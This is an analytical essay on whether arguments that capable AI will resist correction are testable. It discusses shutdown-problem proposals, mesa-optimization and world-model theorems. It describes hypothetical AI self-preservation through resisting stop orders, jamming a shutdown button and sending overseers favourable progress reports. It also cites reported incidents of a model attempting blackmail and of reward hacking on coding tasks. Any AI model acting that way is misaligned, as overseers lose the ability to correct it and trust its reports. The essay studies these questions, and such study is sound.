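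He is right that if two theories give every observation the same probability, no observation can favor one over the other. We then have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how plausible each was to begin with, and he thought critics should say openly that they are doing this. Barnett partly did, saying that the record of past technologies made catastrophe unlikely from the start. But MIRI can defend itself by pointing to equal probabilities only if its members have said how probable the observations are on their theory, and Barnett was complaining that they hadn't.

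### Popper and the missing planet

The usual meaning of "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out something we could observe. For example, a single black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans could prove it.

Under Popper's criterion, a claim can be falsifiable even though its denial is not. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes its denial, "there is a black swan somewhere". "AI will one day kill everyone" has the same form as the denial, since it sets no deadline. The competence argument makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently capable system will resist correction, and one such system that accepted correction would refute it. This test only works if the argument's defenders say beforehand what counts as sufficiently capable.

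Even then, a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws give the path of Uranus only if we also assume that we know of every large body pulling on it. Philosophers call this an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers blamed that assumption and found Neptune. Some of them tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. Popper knew that people can always save a theory by changing its auxiliary assumptions, so he asked that any change make the theory easier to test. Both proposed planets met this condition, because astronomers could work out where to look for them.

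The absence of plotting AI systems raises the same problem. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, pointed out that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. A system may not try to escape or win unless it is aware that it can. So "capable systems resist" implies "this chatbot will plot" only if we also assume that the chatbot understands its situation and could succeed.

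S.K.'s reply is a good one, and it makes the lack of plots much weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. But it blames an auxiliary assumption, so S.K. needs to offer an independent way to test that assumption. This isn't hard, because researchers can measure separately whether a system could carry on without its operators, whether it knows this, and whether it suspects a test. If a system could carry on, knows that it could, and doesn't suspect a test, but still doesn't resist, S.K.'s explanation doesn't apply. Someone who then looks for a fourth condition is like the astronomers who tried to save Newton's theory of gravity by searching for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

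S.K. is less convincing on whether developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI's models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves its systems step by step and notices the dangerous one late. The scenario describes how this approach could fail, but it isn't evidence that it will.

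### How much is obedience worth?

Popper's yes-or-no test also fits badly with theories that deal in probabilities. Kokotajlo noted that mainstream theories in cosmology give some tiny probability to almost any experience, so no observation strictly contradicts them. Likelihood ratios avoid this difficulty. We take the probability of an observation on one theory, divide it by the probability on the rival, and multiply our previous odds by the result:

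new odds = old odds × P(observation | theory) / P(observation | rival)

Suppose that a weak AI system obeys an instruction to stop with probability 0.90 if the competence argument is right, and 0.95 if a more optimistic rival is right. We start with even odds and watch it obey once. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so we have learned very little. After ten independent observations of obedience, the odds are

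(0.90/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58 to 1

Someone who gave the competence argument a 50 per cent chance should now give it about 37 per cent.

We can learn much more from a better observation. Suppose a system has kept a six-month project going through many setbacks. Separate tests show that it knows how a shutdown would affect the project and that it could prevent one, and it has no sign that the situation is staged. Its developers haven't specifically trained it to accept shutdown. They tell it to stop before the work is finished. A defender of the competence argument might put the chance that it obeys at 0.20, and a critic might put it at 0.90.

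| Observation | Probability on the theory | Probability on the rival | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system obeys ten times | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 1 |
| Weak system refuses once | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 |
| Capable system obeys once | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 to 1 |
| Capable system refuses once | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |

All these probabilities are invented, but they show what the two sides would have to settle. One act of obedience by the capable system provides as much evidence as about 28 such acts by the weak one. If the defender says 0.20 is too low, she can choose another number, as long as she does so before anyone gives the order.

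The same arithmetic applies to the essay's point that millions of people use AI systems every day without uncovering a plot. A hundred independent observations of the weak system would bring the odds down to about 1 to 220, which is close to a refutation. But a million conversations with one model are not a million independent observations, because the same training affects all of them. And if obedience by weak systems is equally probable under the theory and its rival, no number of conversations will change the odds.

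Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that a model's claim to be friendly reveals little about its inner workings, because its developers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of a plot we rightly ignore the second possibility.

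We ignore the possibility that a colleague's cookies are poisoned because poisoners are rare and we know a lot about people. The cookies don't rule it out, since a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring them. If the office had dismissed everyone who failed to bake, which is closer to how companies train chatbots, the cookies would also be weak evidence of generosity. That still wouldn't be a reason to suspect poison. Any such reason has to come from elsewhere, and the book's comes largely from the analogy with evolution.

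Yudkowsky and Soares do treat some behaviour as informative. They list six kinds of incident that they say look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, including a Claude model attempting blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users. The table shows that it can be legitimate to give bad behaviour more weight than good. One refusal by the weak system outweighs about a dozen acts of obedience, because refusals are rare on both theories but twice as likely on one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares still can't ignore good behaviour, because if incidents raise their confidence, a long stretch without incidents has to lower it a little.

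An incident also has to be more likely on their theory than on the rival, which is doubtful for some items on the list. One is a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. A commenter under the repost pointed out that researchers knew about such behavior before MIRI existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a program earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew that literature would expect an AI system to cheat on badly scored coding tasks, whatever they thought about alien drives.

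One participant in the 2024 discussion applied the same reasoning to MIRI, whose members seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, different observations would have made them less confident, so the theory must have been testable. Another participant replied that mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. MIRI's confidence may have grown that way, but then it is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and critics can fairly ask to see that reasoning. A third participant listed what had changed his mind, mostly other people's poor arguments and the visible flaws in their safety plans. From this he predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of how to make AI safe. That is a real prediction, but it concerns researchers rather than AI systems.

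### Not yet testable, or protected?

A claim can be hard to test because the thing it describes doesn't exist yet, or because the people who hold it have framed it so that nothing could count against it. Only the second is a fault in the reasoning, and both the book and the essay contain examples of each.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the "gap" is mostly of the first kind. They write that before AI becomes superintelligent, engineers can test their ideas on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that afterwards the ideas have to work on the first try. Nobody can check this today, but as AI improves, people can check whether the change is as abrupt as the word "gap" suggests. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such an abrupt change. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a stage in which, like Microsoft, they can resist control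 in some circumstances but couldn't take over the world.

If the essay is right about that, its title is wrong. During such a stage, some systems would sometimes be able to resist correction, and we could see whether they did. The essay says people will be able to observe and correct problems in this period. The competence argument would then be testable well before any catastrophe.

The book's online material also compares AI systems to captive dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't matter whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Good behaviour by young dragons can't count against this claim, because they aren't mature yet. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the claim testable by saying how old a dragon has to be before its good behaviour counts. One reader who liked the Mechanize essay suspected that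 they would be just as confident if none of the six incidents had happened. They could answer him by naming a result that would lower their estimate.

Barnett and colleagues also make a claim that is hard to refute. They say that all six incidents are "distinctly human" and fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. Grok's praise of Hitler counts as human on this view because Hitler was himself a person and an antisemite. By that standard it is hard to think of any harmful behaviour that would count as alien, since people have done nearly everything. S.K. offered a possible counterexample in GPT-4o's fascination with spirals, which it urged users to post about on Reddit, but a determined critic could probably find a human mystic who did much the same. The claim becomes testable if it is about how often AI systems do these things compared with people in similar situations.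 Barnett and colleagues begin to make that comparison when they say that such behaviour is as rare in chatbots as in humans, but they give no figures.

In any case, attributing an AI's behavior to "human drives" would do little to reassure someone worried about whether it would accept correction. People generally resist being killed, and many resist being told to abandon their life's work. A system that had learned its motives from us might well do the same.

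The essay's claim that "you do get what you train for" can be tested without waiting for superintelligence. Researchers can train a network towards one aim and look for a different one in situations that did not occur in training.

In the 2024 discussion, Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said no, explaining that Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years many times and that he wouldn't tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable." Kokotajlo replied that he thought of his own views as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme.

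## Does pursuing an outcome entail resisting correction?

The competence argument ends by inferring that a system which pursues an outcome will resist anyone who tries to stop it. Suppose we grant everything up to that point. The system that the town asked for a footbridge really does want the bridge, and it chooses its actions because it predicts they will get the bridge built. When the council orders it to stop, it will resist only if some further premises hold:

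- The bridge still matters to the system after the council has cancelled it.
- The system understands that stopping would prevent the bridge.
- It can resist at a cost it is willing to pay.
- Nothing else it values gives it a strong enough reason to accept the order.

None of these is part of what "pursuing an outcome" means. Soares relies on the last of them, without stating it, when he describes the overseer as one more obstacle.

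### What the system gains by resisting

Suppose a finished bridge is worth 100 to the system, which has a 0.9 chance of finishing it if nobody intervenes. Resisting the council's order is sure to work but loses 5 in value, perhaps through the time and materials used. If the system complies, there will be no bridge, but the system places some value *w* on having complied.

Resist: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

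Comply: *w*

The threshold is a *w* of 85, so a system with a *w* of 80 resists and one with a *w* of 90 stops work. Both systems assign the same value to the bridge, would build it equally well, and choose by predicting and ranking outcomes.

The other premises fit into the same sum. Let *u* be the probability, in the system's view, that obeying would really prevent the bridge, and *r* the probability that resisting would work. The system then resists only when

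*r* × *u* × 90 − 5 > *w*

| What we change | Value of resisting | Value of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with *w* at 0 | 85 | 0 | Resists |
| A cancelled bridge is worth nothing to the system | −5 | 0 | Complies |
| It sees only a 5% chance that obeying would prevent the bridge | −0.5 | 0 | Complies |
| Resisting has only a 5% chance of working | −0.5 | 0 | Complies |
| It puts a weight of 90 on complying | 85 | 90 | Complies |

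Competence does support two of the premises. A system that can run a year-long building project will probably understand what a stop order does, and it will often have a way around it. But competence alone does not seem to settle whether a cancelled bridge still matters to the system, or how large *w* is.

### When the order changes what the system wants

A system that wants whatever the town currently asks for has no reason to build a bridge the town has cancelled. A system can also accept the cancellation because it isn't sure that its goal is right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI system is a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, but concedes that this argument assumes the system treats its goal as settled. Without that assumption, "the sign can flip", meaning that people's power to override the system can be an advantage to it.

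Suppose the council's order makes the system suspect that the bridge would be a disaster, worth −100. If it still gives the bridge a probability *g* of being worth 100, resisting is worth

0.9 × (100*g* − 100(1 − *g*)) − 5 = 180*g* − 95

which is positive only if *g* is above about 0.53. With even odds, the system stops, although it puts no value on complying as such. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made this idea well known in a 2019 book. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, quotes his claim that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off".

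The protection lasts only while the council knows something the system doesn't. Once the system is confident that it understands what people want, an order to stop gives it no new information. In his 2021 post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes describes an AI that prefers whatever future its overseer would prefer. Such an AI might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to find out what that future is, and then bring it about.

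The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes changing how the system values a change of goal. His agent maximises expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions, so it may accept a new goal that it expects to satisfy well. This could work when the new goal is easier. But it also seems to give the agent a reason to welcome easy goals and resist hard ones, regardless of which goal the people correcting it want it to have.

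### Wanting something later and wanting something now

Byrnes's 2021 post is mainly about where a weight like *w* could come from. He separates preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, ideally long after, from all other preferences, which can depend on what happens along the way. Wanting the universe to end up with lots of paperclips is purely about the future. Wanting humans to remain in control is a preference of the second kind, because an AI that seized power would violate it even if it gave the power back a century later. The same AI would satisfy a preference that humans merely *end up* in control.

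He then sketches an AI with both kinds of preference. It thinks up plans, gives each one score for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. He expects it to be capable of long-range planning and invention, because people also have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. He admits that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI that pursued only paperclips.

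Byrnes says such a system wouldn't choose to rewrite itself to stop caring about control, because that plan would score very badly on control, although it might change itself by accident. He doesn't yet have an answer for strange situations where the concept of "control" breaks down.

One reader raised a problem with an AI that merely prefers histories in which people press the off switch and it turns off. The AI only wants the two events to coincide, and it can arrange that by manipulating whether people press the switch. But people want the switch to work whenever they choose to press it.

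In the bridge example, *w*, the bonus for obeying a stop order, is hard to set. An undisturbed project is worth 90 to the system, so if *w* is 95, the system would rather receive a stop order than finish the bridge, and has a reason to provoke one. To make it obey orders without inviting them, *w* must be between 85 and 90, a range only as wide as the cost of resisting. If the bridge is worth 110 instead of 100, the range becomes 94 to 99, and a bonus of 87 is no longer enough.

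We could make *w* a penalty for resisting instead. The choice still flips at 85, and the penalty can be as large as we like without giving the system an incentive to get itself stopped. But the system now loses the whole 90 if it is ordered to stop, so it has a strong incentive to keep the council from giving that order, for instance by sending favorable progress reports. The designer has to make the penalty cover this kind of influence too.

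A valuable enough task also outweighs any finite penalty for evading shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon conclude in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that the utility gap that rules out evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than the utilities of tasks. An agent with such a gap violates the continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like the person who pays to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. Taken literally, the rule may make the agent useless, since it would give up building any bridge to reduce its chance of evading shutdown by a billionth, and might decide that building nothing is safest.

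### Is a mixed motive still consequentialist?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls a system a pure consequentialist if it cares only about how things turn out, and an impure one if it also has other preferences. He strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished, but he thinks it could have other kinds too. He says Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect pure consequentialism by default.

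Jeremy Gillen, who had criticised drafts of the essay, objected in the comments that this was a straw man. He said nobody he knew had argued that AI or rational people can care only about the distant future, and gave people spending money at theme parks as a counterexample. Byrnes offered the example of an AI that wants a particular person to keep power continuously. If it only wanted him to have power eventually, its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather all the power for itself and hand it over later. Gillen said he would still call the continuous preference consequentialist, because "the consequences are the primary factor that determines the actions". Byrnes added a note that he might be misreading Yudkowsky, but kept his own use of "consequentialist".

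Gillen and Byrnes hardly disagreed about what advanced AI will be like, since Gillen also expected it to be what Byrnes calls impure. But how they use "consequentialist" matters a great deal to the competence argument. In Gillen's sense, it is easy to believe that highly capable AI will be consequentialist, and Byrnes believes it. This sense includes an AI that wants people to stay in control throughout, even though it would let them switch it off. In Byrnes's strict sense, a pure consequentialist puts no value on complying for its own sake, so *w* is zero and resistance is much more likely. But the claim that capable AI will be consequentialist in this sense is much stronger, and Gillen doesn't defend it. Someone who uses the loose sense to describe capable systems and the strict sense to predict resistance is equivocating, as Christiano said Soares's defenders did with "want".

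Gillen's more serious objection was that a weight on complying might not last. An AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, whereas one that wants more people to live will want its successor to share that goal. He compared rules about one's own conduct to disgust at picking up insects, since someone who feels it may be happy to let another person pick them up. Similarly, a system that would never block a stop order itself could write a program that does.

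Ryan Greenblatt replied that integrity isn't like disgust. He argued that if people ask an AI with real integrity to build a successor that keeps humans in control, it will either try to or tell them that it won't. He also found it bizarre that someone would endorse a rule without passing it on, since one's future self is a successor too. Gillen accepted that such an AI would pass on its values, but said nobody knows how to build those values so that they survive a large increase in intelligence.

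Byrnes's own answer seems to me the most useful because he says what to aim for. A system that wants humans to remain in control wants this whoever is acting, so it has as much reason to pass on that wish as it would a wish for paperclips. A system that is merely averse to pressing "cancel" on the council's order has no such reason.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley proposes leaving a gap in the system's preferences. In 2024 he proved three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. Roughly, agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer it either pressed or unpressed, and patient agents will accept early losses to get their way later.

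*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions that Thornley uses to get from an agent's preferences to its behaviour. One is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the shutdown button, which sets *w* to zero. The formal proof that agents will interfere with their shutdown therefore has to assume that they don't mind interfering.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. Suppose the bridge-builder is equally likely to be shut down in June or to run until December. It can spend some of its budget on jamming the shutdown button, which cuts the chance of a June shutdown to 1 per cent.

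| | Value if it runs until June | Value if it runs until December | Chance of June shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Jam the button | 5 | 95 | 1% |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser gets 55 by leaving the button alone and about 94 by jamming it, so it jams the button. Thornley's agent compares June outcomes only with other June outcomes, and December outcomes only with other December outcomes. Jamming is worse in both comparisons, and the agent ignores the change in the odds, so it leaves the button alone. It is still useful because it prefers a good bridge to a bad one at either length. Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, an agent with gaps of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Unlike Russell's approach, this doesn't require the agent to be unsure of its goal.

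The proposal covers shutdown but not redirection. If the council wants to turn the bridge-builder into a ferry-builder without switching it off, both futures may last until December, and the agent is free to prefer the one with a bridge. This may not matter much, since people could shut it down first and retrain it afterwards. The gap in the agent's preferences also gives it no reason to repair a broken button, or to make sure that any system it builds has one. And an agent that ignores the odds of running longer might neglect to charge its battery, unless it is trained to treat a flat battery differently from a pressed button.

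A bigger worry is whether the gap would survive training. If developers score their system on finished bridges, an early shutdown lowers the score, and training pushes the system towards preferring December. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Their results show only that training can produce the gap when little is at stake.

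### Does a safe system need the right long-term aims?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, addressed this question in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that training may well give AI systems strange motives, and that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term aims would leave a world with almost no value by human standards. But he thinks developers need systems that follow instructions safely, not systems whose long-term aims they would trust under such extreme optimisation. For safe instruction-following, he argues, the important motives are those that make a system reject opportunities to escape control.

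He thinks these motives leave more room for error. Image classifiers misread doctored pictures that would fool no person, yet they can be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a system's reasons for refusing to seize power might be quite alien, and might even fail on some imaginable input, without causing harm. They only have to hold up on the dangerous inputs that the system actually receives. In the bridge example, nobody needs to know whether the penalty for resisting is 120 or 200, or exactly what the system counts as resisting, as long as the penalty is large enough whenever the council gives an order.

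Carlsmith describes an AI's incentives with four quantities, and *w* is the one he calls inhibition. Ambition is how much the system wants what it could gain by going rogue, here 90. Satisfaction is how content it is with its best option other than going rogue. If stopping work on the bridge frees the system to build a ferry worth 30 to it, a *w* of just over 55 is enough. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid being caught. If resistance fails half the time, and failure takes away a further 40, then resisting is worth only 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 20. Developers can therefore try to change several of these quantities at once, without having to make any of them perfect.

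He concedes that some familiar worries remain. One is the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a system that strongly pursues an outcome avoids the forbidden route and takes the closest one it does not refuse. The cheerful progress reports are an example. Another is that a system might fake good motives during training. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations. He is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which people could use for safety research. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on these refusals in systems smarter than humans that have alien drives.

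His argument refutes the view that a safe AI must share our long-term values. It does not show that developers can make the refusals strong enough, and people who expect AI to resist correction doubt that they can.

### What hard tasks do to the weights

The opposing argument is that a system able to do hard things in the real world will care about outcomes so strongly that its scruples no longer restrain it. Byrnes examines three arguments of this sort in *Foom & Doom 2*, one of which is that pure consequentialists will outcompete the rest. He replies that an AI needs only enough consequentialism to get ahead and then prevent rivals from appearing. He notes that John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, but that a million very fast copies of him could probably do that.

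Another argument is that when a mixed system reflects on itself, its concern for outcomes will override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this treats optimisation as an outside force acting on the system, when a system optimises whatever it wants to optimise. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her ingenuity to be one rather than to look for loopholes.

He takes the argument from training much more seriously. Training selects for high reward, and in the limit the highest scorers may be systems that pursue only reward. He thinks this points to something "real and scary" for the brain-like AI he expects, if it is trained with the usual kinds of reward. He worries less about language models, but doesn't know whether developers can train them to succeed at tasks without making them at all more ruthless.

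To finish a bridge that is hard to build, the system must value the bridge enough to outweigh the trouble of carrying on. If repairing flood damage counts as 60 against continuing and the bridge has an expected value of 90, the system will keep working. A penalty of 200 for resisting the council doesn't affect that decision, because repairing flood damage isn't resisting the council. So difficulty sets a minimum for how much the system values the outcome, without limiting how much it values accepting correction.

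The opposing case is stronger when the penalty is fixed. If the system pursues a later project despite setbacks it values at -5,000, it must value the outcome at more than 5,000, so a penalty of 200 no longer restrains it. Developers would have to make the penalty grow with the task. Training could also erode the penalty if graders count every cancelled bridge as a failure, or strengthen it if they mark down a bridge whose builder ignored the council.

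A more general argument is that almost any set of preferences favours staying on. Alex Turner and colleagues proved results of roughly this kind in 2021. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on gives the system a choice of nine others. If we shuffle the values of the ten states at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best one requires staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do. Most rearrangements of a surgeon's values would make her dangerous, but her patients reasonably don't worry about this, because nobody has rearranged her values. Training doesn't shuffle an AI system's values at random either, though we know much less about what it does instead.

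The last step of the competence argument therefore holds only if a system meets the four premises. Such a system will resist correction, and the reasoning is as simple as comparing 85 with *w*. But the definition of a consequentialist doesn't imply the premises, and the two about values depend on training. Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make acceptance of correction stable, so that small errors tend to correct themselves. Others expect training to produce systems that protect their goals and hide that they are doing so. *The Veto Variable* compares these views and concludes that no existing result decides between them.

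## Can the claim be restated as one about internal mechanism?

Arbital's four-part definition of a consequentialist is about what happens inside a system, so a defender of the competence argument can escape the charge of tautology by claiming that highly capable AI systems really do work that way. On this mechanistic reading, the claim is:

*AI systems that people train to a given level of general competence will contain a model of the consequences of actions, a way of ranking those consequences, and a search that selects actions by that ranking.*

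Researchers would have to define the level of competence before testing the claim, without referring to a system's internal workings. They could define it as "able to finish a year-long engineering project unlike any in its training." If they then examined a system that had finished such a project and found no search in it, the claim would be false. This version of the claim is about internal mechanism, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to understand what outcome pumps do before asking how they work.

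### Behaving like an agent without being built like one

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Kumar later put the same question to Yudkowsky. Garrabrant suggested that such an architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal, which is close to the mechanistic reading. He thought his question was badly specified, and he noted that the answer is trivially yes if agent-like behaviour is defined as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. It is harder to get a yes without that definition. *Agent structure problem*, a reference page on the subject, states a weaker conjecture, that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure.

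The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible record of observations. It can behave exactly like an agent without predicting or searching. Like Yudkowsky's rulebook, it would be unmanageably large, with 2¹⁰⁰ entries (about 10³⁰) for a hundred yes-or-no observations. Garrabrant also doubted that it was a direct counterexample, because perhaps only an agent-like process could find the right entries.

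A commenter raised the case of the Sphex wasp, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. In the well-known story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it inspects the inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it will do this many times. Like the spider's web, this routine comes from natural selection.

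Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture allows for both cases, since the agent-like architecture may be in the program itself, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. He wanted to count evolution as agent-like, though he suspected that it can't get much beyond wasps without producing something that itself optimises.

That version is too broad to support the competence argument. Training is a search for numbers that make a network score well, so every trained network has a search in its history, and the conjecture is true of all of them, including those that only classify photographs. A search that ended before the network was deployed can't take account of an off switch that the network first encounters afterwards. For the mechanism to imply that a system will resist being switched off, the search has to be inside the system and still running.

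*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no such search, although the person who designed it was one. If training produces a network that runs such a search itself, the paper calls that network a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a learned optimiser.

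They also saw that we can attribute an objective to the bottle cap, which is to do whatever bottle caps do. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot is constructed the same way. Their definition excludes the bottle cap because it doesn't use that objective to choose anything.

Their example of why the difference matters is a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors, whereas one that had merely memorised turns would probably get lost. So if we find a search inside a network, we have some reason to expect its skill to carry over to new situations, but we still don't know what it will use the skill for.

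The definition doesn't match the mechanistic reading exactly. A network could search through possible outputs without predicting their effects, and a network's ranking might be spread across thousands of small preferences rather than explicitly represented anywhere. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives, but the competence argument requires search to be something like both.

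### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and so a model of consequences. The proof assumes very little about the agent but quite a lot about the environment: it has finitely many states, the agent can observe everything, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*.

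A goal in their sense is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching the storeroom and then opening the door, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. It counts as competent up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if its probability of achieving each goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability for that goal. They don't assume that the agent is rational or has any particular architecture.

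The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to learn this probability from a robot's choices, without looking inside the robot. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the robot must turn left to bet that the door will open at most *k* times, or right to bet that it will open more than *k* times. A competent robot turns right when *k* is 50 and left when *k* is 90. A robot that always takes the better bet switches at *k* = 70, so we estimate the probability as 70 out of 100. By repeating this for every state and action, we can write down the rules of the robot's whole world.

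Less competent robots give less accurate answers. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, this gives:

| Depth of goals (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must therefore have an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. The exception is an agent that only aims at the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, so it doesn't need a model.

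They also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are worse for random ones, and δ has to be below one half. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

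This result is better than the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem is about the environment's real probabilities, and an agent that didn't reflect them would fail at its goals.

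But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. If somebody managed to build a lookup table that met the standard of competence, it too would "contain a world model", because we could question it about the lever in the same way. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Other researchers use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Anyone who cites the theorem in support of the mechanistic reading should say which meaning they intend.

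The theorem also doesn't give the agent a goal of its own. The robot at the lever would pursue either goal we gave it, having the door open at most 70 times or more than 70 times, and we relied on this to extract its knowledge. The system that builds bridges or runs ferries on request is similar. An agent that dropped our goals in favour of its own would fail the theorem's test of competence. Real systems may well have standing goals too, but an accurate model of the world is equally useful for any goal, so finding such a model in a system doesn't show which goals, if any, the system will keep when people ask it to stop.

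### From hard research to search

To show that a system also has a ranking and a search, the defender needs an argument about how the system could use what it knows. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) gives the fullest one. Jeremy Gillen is the critic who argued with Byrnes about impure consequentialists, and Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay. The paper considers AI systems that can do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, and its argument is roughly as follows.

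1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. The obstacles are too new and too varied for a system to have memorised a response to each.
3. So the system has to work out responses as it meets the obstacles, which requires some means of recognising the actions that lead to success.
4. So its behaviour will be well described as taking actions in order to achieve outcomes.

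Gillen and Barnett add that the system will have to learn facts and skills that its training couldn't supply. Manhattan Project scientists, for instance, invented a way to calculate difficult integrals by random sampling. People could decide what the system should learn next, but they expect this to slow the research a great deal, so they think the system will direct its own learning.

They call a goal consequentialist if the final state of the world settles whether the system has achieved it, so that knowing which actions it took would tell us nothing more:

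P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

They expect powerful systems to combine outcome goals, such as curing cancer, with constraints, such as "always act kindly", and they deny that such systems must pursue outcomes "by any means necessary". They argue separately that training will probably get both wrong.

Gillen and Barnett present their conclusion as a claim about behaviour. They say they haven't described what happens inside these systems, and that they expect it to be a mess, as it is in humans. But their third step does concern the internals, because a system that works out its responses has to do so somewhere. If that step is right, something like a search must be present, however messy.

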